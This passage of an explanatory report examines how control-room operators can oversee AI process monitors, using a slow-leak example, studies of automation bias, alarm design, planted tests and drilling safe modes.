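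Cutting control-room staff requires a different kind of evidence, because operators may contribute most during a few hours of serious trouble each year. In 2001, HSE published a method for assessing such cuts. It tests whether a proposed team could detect, diagnose and recover from specific accident scenarios in time, including at night and when someone is away from the console. Adapting it to AI would mean adding scenarios in which the AI monitor misses the hazard or gives the wrong diagnosis. Havtil's requirement to test how people, AI and the organisation work together supports a similar approach, but neither regulator has set a pass mark for such a test.

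## How can human oversight of an AI monitor be made to work?

Regulators expect people to oversee AI monitors but have not set a minimum standard for that oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They say that catching an AI's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can recognise them and whether the available interventions work. In a plant, the overseer also needs enough time.

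### Four conditions, tested on a slow leak

Suppose a vessel with a floor area of 20 square metres holds light hydrocarbon liquid five metres deep. It stands idle overnight, with its outlet valve open to a standby pump. A flange at the pump starts to leak 100 litres an hour, and the pool becomes dangerous after four hours. The leak lowers the level in the vessel by half a centimetre an hour. Batches usually arrive warm, and cooling by one degree an hour lowers the level by about the same amount, so the AI monitor has learned to classify a slow fall as normal. This batch has already cooled, but the monitor has no temperature reading, so it still reports "normal".

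The operator first has to notice that the level is falling. No alarm sounds, and on a screen scaled from zero to six metres the level looks flat all night. On a trend scaled to ten centimetres, the operator might notice the fall after two hours, when it reaches one centimetre.

That uses two of the four available hours. If the operator checks the trend every hour, another hour may pass before the next check. Allowing 15 minutes for diagnosis and 30 for a field operator to walk to the valve and close it brings the total to three hours and 45 minutes. If the operator checks only every two hours, the total rises to four hours and 45 minutes, which is too late.

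The operator also has to know the process well enough to reject the AI's verdict, which in this case means knowing that a cold batch should not keep shrinking. Knowing how a neural network works would not help the operator make that judgment.

Finally, the operator needs a valve that works and the authority to close it without waiting for a manager. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

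The operator must meet all four conditions to stop the leak in time. If the chance of meeting each one is 95 per cent, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of meeting all four is 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent overall, which matches the most credit the standards allow for a human response, requires about 97.4 per cent on each.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites another list of requirements, from Sterz and colleagues, which includes the overseer's state of mind. It has four items: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control (which a very tired person lacks) and the intention to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every one, and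 found this ineffective and frustrating. A refinery operator with too many AI verdicts to check has the same problem, although marking exams is very different work.

### Showing doubt as well as a verdict

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, shows how probable the hazard is. The earlier camera example can be split into two grades by using its strictest threshold for "probable" and the threshold of one false alarm in 100,000 images for "possible". With one fire a month, the result is:

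| Grade | False alarms a month | Share of fires | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 13 | 62% | 1 in 22 |
| Possible | 1,300 | 27% | 1 in 4,800 |
| No alarm | – | 11% | – |

The model is no more accurate than before, but the operator can now give the 13 serious alarms proper attention. However, people will probably ignore the lower-grade alarms, which include more than a quarter of the fires. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, found that graded alerts could help people divide their attention between a tracking task and a monitoring task without necessarily adding to their mental load. This supports using graded alerts in a busy control room, though the study used a laboratory task.

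A graded alarm won't help operators catch a slow leak if the score stays low. Showing the monitor's uncertainty might help, for instance by marking the verdict "normal, temperature unknown". Markussen and colleagues want systems to warn operators when faults make the systems' information unreliable. But a model can assign high confidence to a wrong verdict when a hazard is outside its training data, and the display will then show too little uncertainty.

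Explanations can also help people oversee an AI monitor. Markussen and colleagues distinguish explainability, which helps people understand the logic behind an output, from transparency, which shows what the system is doing now and is set to do next. For urgent decisions, they suggest showing a few essential readings and a short description of the proposed action.

Explaining an AI's recommendations does not always improve people's judgement. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied people working with an AI about as accurate as they were, and found that explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. Markussen and colleagues expect language models to add to this problem, because a well-written plan sounds convincing.

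If the monitor gave the explanation "level falling because the liquid is cooling" for the vessel, most operators would be reassured. If it also displayed a live temperature trend, they could see that the temperature was steady and the explanation was wrong. An explanation is therefore most useful when it names a cause that the operator can check against a separate instrument.

### Practising for the AI's failures

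In the Berlin experiments, students who had seen the aid miss faults during training caught later misses much more often, but were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. By contrast, *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that teaching people about automation bias reduced the errors they made by following wrong advice, but not the errors they made when the automation gave no alert. The two results suggest that a plant needs both kinds of training, and that experiencing a miss prepares people better for a leak that triggers no alarm than being taught about automation bias does. An engineer quoted in JPT's *Drilling automation* says drillers need training in the automation as well as in drilling.

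Periods of manual work are a second way to keep people practised. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulator while automation monitored the engine gauges. All groups were poor at detecting the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some people then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, these people detected significantly more of its failures than those who had used it throughout.

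Ten minutes without the AI is a small sacrifice, although the experiment cannot show whether the benefit lasts through a month of shifts. A plant could get a similar effect without switching the AI off if the software hid its assessment of a vessel until the operator had recorded a judgement, but still sounded an alarm immediately if it detected a leak.

Planted tests also produce a measurement. Airports use a method called threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. Screeners therefore see targets more often and get feedback, which they seldom get from real weapons.

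Good laboratory evidence supports the principle. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that people missed far more targets when only 1 or 2 per cent of images contained one than when half did. Several remedies failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people search better even when targets were rare again.

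For the vessel, the company could replay a recorded leak on the operator's screens once a week while the AI still shows "normal". If a crew finds 42 of 52 such leaks in a year, its detection rate is 81 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 68 to 90. If the monitor misses one leak in 20, the monitor and crew together would miss about one in 100. The figure would apply only to leaks like those in the tests, and only while the tests continue.

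The tests also bring risks. The company has to monitor the real readings during each test and end it before anyone closes a valve. If the false leak appears in the level reading but not in the related pressure or flow readings, crews will learn to recognise tests. They may also start to assume that every odd reading is a test, so they must treat each one as real until the software identifies it as a test.

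### Second checkers, second sensors and limits on workload

Adding a second person may not make oversight more reliable. Skitka and colleagues also compared two-person crews with people working alone, and the crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong directions. When the system shows "normal", the second operator has the same reason to relax as the first.

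A second person helps more if they have different information or a different task. A field operator at the vessel with a portable gas detector can find the leak without knowing what the AI reported. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns in the AI's results over days or weeks. An engineer who reviewed a month of overnight results might notice that the monitor classifies every slow fall as cooling, even in cold batches. This review would be too late to catch tonight's leak, but it could prevent a later one.

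A second kind of sensor is usually better than either, because it doesn't depend on a person staying alert. A gas or liquid detector beside the pump does not use the level reading, so a faulty level model cannot affect it.

The number of vessels or units that one operator covers determines how often each gets a careful check. If a check takes three minutes and the operator can spare 20 minutes an hour, the operator can check six vessels an hour. If the company assigns 30 because the AI is watching them, each gets a check every five hours, which is longer than the leak takes to become dangerous. The limit depends on the length of a check, the operator's other work and the speed of the hazard, so a fixed number for the whole industry would make little sense. A company can work out its own number and test it in drills before it cuts staff.

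### AI advice in a simulated control room

A European research project that includes Maria Chiara Leva of Technological University Dublin tested AI advice on the simulated formaldehyde plant. The first of two papers, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), compared 47 people in two groups. Both groups had on-screen procedures, and one also had an AI suggestion box that predicted the fault before the alarm, gave its cause, shortened the procedure and recommended an exact control setting.

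Two models produced the advice. An influence diagram, which experts build as a network of causes, decisions and probabilities, identified the fault. A second model, trained by trial and error, then calculated the setting. For a future version, Abbas and colleagues propose showing that setting only if it falls inside a range from the influence diagram. This is a sensible check on a learned model, but it would not help with a fault missing from the diagram.

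People with the AI reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload, but the plant ended up in much the same condition in both groups. The AI group scored lower on both measures of situation awareness, although the paper's abstract reports an increase. Eye tracking from one scenario showed that they focused more on the AI's suggestions than on the procedures. During the alarm flood, they had trouble following the recommended settings precisely.

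One person followed only the AI's suggestions, another relied on the ordinary procedures and a third compared the two. People who thought it important to check the AI's advice opened more plant displays.

Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's settings as optimal and scored people partly by how closely they followed them, so an operator who rightly rejected bad advice would have scored poorly. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to good advice but not whether they can detect bad advice, which is an important gap in a test of oversight.

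In the second paper, by Amazu and colleagues, which covers 92 people, AI advice brought clear gains in the easier upsets but not in the alarm flood. The plant, the faults and two of the four kinds of support match those in the first experiment, so the two papers probably share participants and should not count as independent evidence.

Amazu and colleagues also tried to predict which operators would fail, using only records that a control system could collect. They chose such records over eye trackers and other wearable devices, which operators may find intrusive. The records included the number of alarms, how many the operator acknowledged, how many plant displays the operator opened and when the operator last adjusted the controls.

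The paper's better model, a Bayesian network (a map of how variables affect each other's probabilities), was right 89.5 per cent of the time. It identified 78 per cent of the failures, and 84 per cent of its predictions of failure were correct. But one of its inputs was the scenario, which a real control room would not know in advance. Based on the paper's estimates of success rates, a rule using only the scenario, predicting failure for everyone in the hardest one and success for everyone else, would be right about 82 per cent of the time.

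The number of alarms was the most informative input, and the time of an operator's first action had no predictive value. Several measures covered the whole scenario, so the study doesn't show that the model could warn a supervisor early enough to help. The model would have even less information about the slow leak, because there are no alarms to count or acknowledge.

The paper's two prediction models also disagree about the best support in an alarm flood. Each figure is the estimated chance of success:

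| Support in the alarm flood | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Original alarms | 22% | 31% |
| Filtered alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The AI group ranks third in one column and first in the other, so the study does not show whether AI advice helps when the operator is most overloaded.

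In Havtil's *AI on human terms*, Jan Tore Ludvigsen, Equinor's head of organisational safety and human factors, describes a proposed AI assistant for the control room. Simulator tests with working operators showed that its decisions were not reliable enough, and Equinor dropped the project. The account gives no error rates, but it shows that a company can find such a problem before installation.

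### Taking back control while drilling

Human oversight is harder in drilling because crews cannot measure much of what happens in the well, and conditions can change quickly. Rodica Mihai and co-authors at the Norwegian research institute NORCE examine this in *A technical perspective to human oversight in complex drilling automation systems*, which Havtil presented in 2026.

Three hypothetical scenarios illustrate how human oversight of AI can fail in drilling. In the first, an autonomous drilling system acts on uncertain data, and the driller has too little insight to intervene in time. In the second, an operator supervises an AI that controls the pressure in the well, but cannot see the basis for its decisions and loses track of the situation. In the third, a language model produces a faulty drilling plan, and people who don't understand the model's limits misuse it.

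The main remedy is Safe Mode Management. When something unexpected happens, the system moves to a temporary safe state instead of stopping abruptly or handing everything to the operator at once. In drilling, this might mean lifting the bit off the bottom of the hole while fluid keeps circulating. This gives the operator time to understand the situation before taking over.

Mihai also argues that someone running the operation needs to see uncertainty and actions, while a supervisor needs to understand the system's limits. Too much information makes the situation harder to follow. Minutes from IADC (2026), the drilling contractors' association, list the more basic need to tell the driller which system is in control and what it is doing.

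The NORCE scenarios are reasoned examples, not trials, so they don't measure how much a safe mode improves the operator's response. A safe mode also needs a trigger, and software that classifies a slow leak as normal won't trigger it. Another of Mihai's suggestions is more relevant to that case. Systems from different suppliers may assess the same situation differently, and software could flag the disagreement. A separate calculation of the vessel's contents, corrected for temperature, would conflict with the AI's assessment within a few hours.

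### Should a person be the last safeguard?

People in this debate disagree about whether a safety plan may depend on an operator to catch what the AI misses. Few of them want to remove operators altogether.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Markussen and colleagues expect this oversight to remain essential for the foreseeable future because AI copes poorly with new and complex situations. Ludvigsen says that human control is crucial and that people understand context better than AI does.

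Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), all from Equinor, say in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that proposed risk plans rely too heavily on people as the "ultimate barrier" and assume that meaningful human control is possible. They would assess AI within the plant's existing barriers. It might act as a barrier itself, monitor the condition of technical barriers or support operators in safety-critical tasks, and in each role it could strengthen or weaken protection. The paper offers a framework rather than experimental evidence, and they acknowledge that the framework still needs practical tools.

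Ludvigsen wants people in control but says they get bored, monitor poorly and trust systems too much. He also objects to suppliers who call a product safe as long as a human is watching, because this passes the responsibility to the user.

The best argument for keeping a human as the last safeguard is that an automatic system responds only to what its designers chose to measure. A field operator can smell a leak that has no detector near it, or notice that two readings make no sense together. The best response is to keep the field operator but not to assume in the risk calculation that someone will notice a problem, because an operator who has accepted hundreds of correct verdicts from the monitor may become what Markussen and colleagues call a trained "button pusher".

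The alternative is automatic detection and shutdown, which Markussen and colleagues want the industry to explore. The usual objection is the cost of spurious trips (shutdowns without a real hazard) and the restarts that follow.

A rough calculation shows when that objection is decisive. Suppose a dangerous state arises once in ten years and the operator fails to stop it one time in ten. An automatic trip that fails one time in 100 would prevent 0.009 accidents a year:

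0.1 × (0.1 − 0.01) = 0.009

If each restart has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an equally bad accident, nine spurious trips a year would cancel the benefit. At one in 100, a single trip a year would more than cancel it.

A conventional sensor might give a false trip signal once in ten years, which is well below both limits. Designers can make false trips rarer by requiring two of three sensors to agree. If technicians repair a false signal within a week and the sensors fail for unrelated reasons, two false signals would coincide about once in 870 years, though shared faults would make this more frequent. The camera monitor, however, would cause about 13 needless shutdowns a month even at its strictest setting. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to let such a monitor stop a plant, but it has little force against a good conventional trip.

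Shutting a system down is not always safe. Markussen and colleagues give the example of a dynamic positioning system, which uses thrusters to hold a floating rig in place. Switching it off would let the rig drift, so the crew needs a second, independent control system that can take over. Sometimes the easiest protection is to keep people out of the danger zone, which reduces the number who could be hurt even if nobody detects the failure.

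The slow leak is well suited to automation. A gas detector at the pump could close the vessel's outlet valve without relying on the AI. Because the vessel is idle, closing the valve by mistake would disrupt almost nothing, and reopening it would be enough to restart.

Many hazards have no such sensor, and a person may be the only independent check. The company then needs evidence from planted tests or drills that its operators catch the AI's misses in time. If the operators don't, the company should not let the AI replace the existing watch. Havtil's *AI on the fast track* similarly says that the lack of ways to detect unsafe conditions independently of the AI will probably limit where companies can safely use it.
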